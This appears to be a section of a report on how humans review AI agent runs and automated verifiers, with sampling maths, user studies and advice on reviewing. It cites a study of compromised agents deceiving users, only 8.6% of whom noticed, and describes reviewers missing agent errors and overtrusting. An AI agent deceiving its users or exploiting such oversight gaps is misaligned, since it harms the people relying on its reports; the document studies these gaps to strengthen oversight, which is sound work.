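Reviewing a small sample of accepted runs can expose a bad verifier but provides little information about a good one. Suppose a reviewer checks 10 of the accepted runs from the example, chosen at random. The lenient verifier accepted 69 runs, 16 of which had actually failed, so the reviewer has only a 6% chance of finding none of those failures. The strict verifier accepted 45 runs, 3 of which had failed, so the chance of finding none is 46%.

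When there are many accepted runs to draw from, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the share of accepted runs that failed and n is the number of runs in the sample.

| Runs in the sample | Chance of finding a failure if 7% failed | Chance if 1% failed | Highest plausible failure rate if the sample has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 89% | 26% | 10% |
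| 60 | 99% | 45% | 5% |
| 100 | over 99% | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | over 99% | 95% | 1% |

The last column gives the failure rate at which a sample would contain no failures only 5% of the time. A reviewer would have to check about 300 accepted runs and find no failures to be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of all accepted runs failed.

A single sample can also include few or no runs of a rare but important kind. If one accepted run in 20 is a payment, a sample of 60 will contain about three payments. The developer should sample payments separately, or have someone check them all.

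These calculations assume that the reviewer notices every failure. If the reviewer notices only half of them, a sample of 60 with no apparent failures is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 10%, rather than 5%.

### What people miss

It may be realistic to expect reviewers to notice only half of the wrong answers. The participants who missed 11 of 24 wrong answers could see the full record and check with a browser. A sensible series of steps can still end with the wrong price, and in an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

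People also tend to look only where the agent looks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight web tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. Each page contained a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users, such as a box that is already ticked. Supervising the agent helped people avoid 10 of the 16 kinds of dark pattern, but they did worse on two. Everyone avoided the other four with or without the agent.

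The supervisors still avoided hidden information in only 33% of cases and unnecessary registration in 25%, although each figure comes from about a dozen people. Several admitted that they had looked only at the product the agent chose. Some of the improvement came from people who stopped the agent when it did something unexpected but hadn't spotted the manipulation.

Failures are even harder to notice when someone has tampered with the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents on tasks such as sorting job applications and managing email. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the work and made the claim easy to check.

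A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent, with no browser involved. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automated checks. The participants knew these checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

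A visible failure made participants more careful, but the effect may have been brief. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This comparison involves only 18 people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Reviewers can let more failures through than the verifier does. If they miss 11 of every 24 failures, they will overlook about 17 of the 37 that the strict verifier correctly rejected, while the verifier wrongly accepts only 3. Reviewers would probably overlook fewer than 17, because they can read the verifier's objection to each rejected run, and the participants in that study had no warning about any particular run.

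### Whether to show the verifier's reasons

In the study by Rosset and colleagues, external annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments after reading the verifier's reasons, nearly always from success to failure.

Some of these changes clearly came from annotators noticing errors they had missed. One annotator had accepted a run in which the agent found a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. In another run, the agent set a filter for weekly cleaning on one site, then recommended a cleaner from a different source without confirming that the cleaner offered weekly visits. The verifier flagged both problems, and the annotator could confirm them in the record.

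However, the direction of the changes doesn't rule out that the annotators deferred to the verifier. The verifier was much stricter than they were at first, rejecting most of the runs they called successes and accepting very few of those they called failures. In most disagreements, then, an annotator could only change a success to a failure, whether they rechecked the evidence or just deferred.

The annotators changed some of their judgments after reading the verifier's reasons, but they still disagreed with it on about a third of the runs they called successes. The changes probably came partly from spotting real errors and partly from deferring to the verifier, but the study can't show how much of each. To find out, the researchers would have had to show annotators some convincing but false objections and count how many they accepted.

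Until someone runs that test, a reviewer should write down a verdict before seeing the verifier's. They can then read its objection, open the cited screenshot, and change their verdict only if the screenshot supports the objection.

This order matters even more for the sample of accepted runs, because the verifier's reasons for accepting a run may lead a reviewer to miss a failure they would otherwise have found. Mixing in some rejected runs keeps the reviewer from guessing the verdict. The developer can also add a few known failed runs. If reviewers catch only 6 of 10 planted failures, they are probably missing about 4 in 10 of the real ones.
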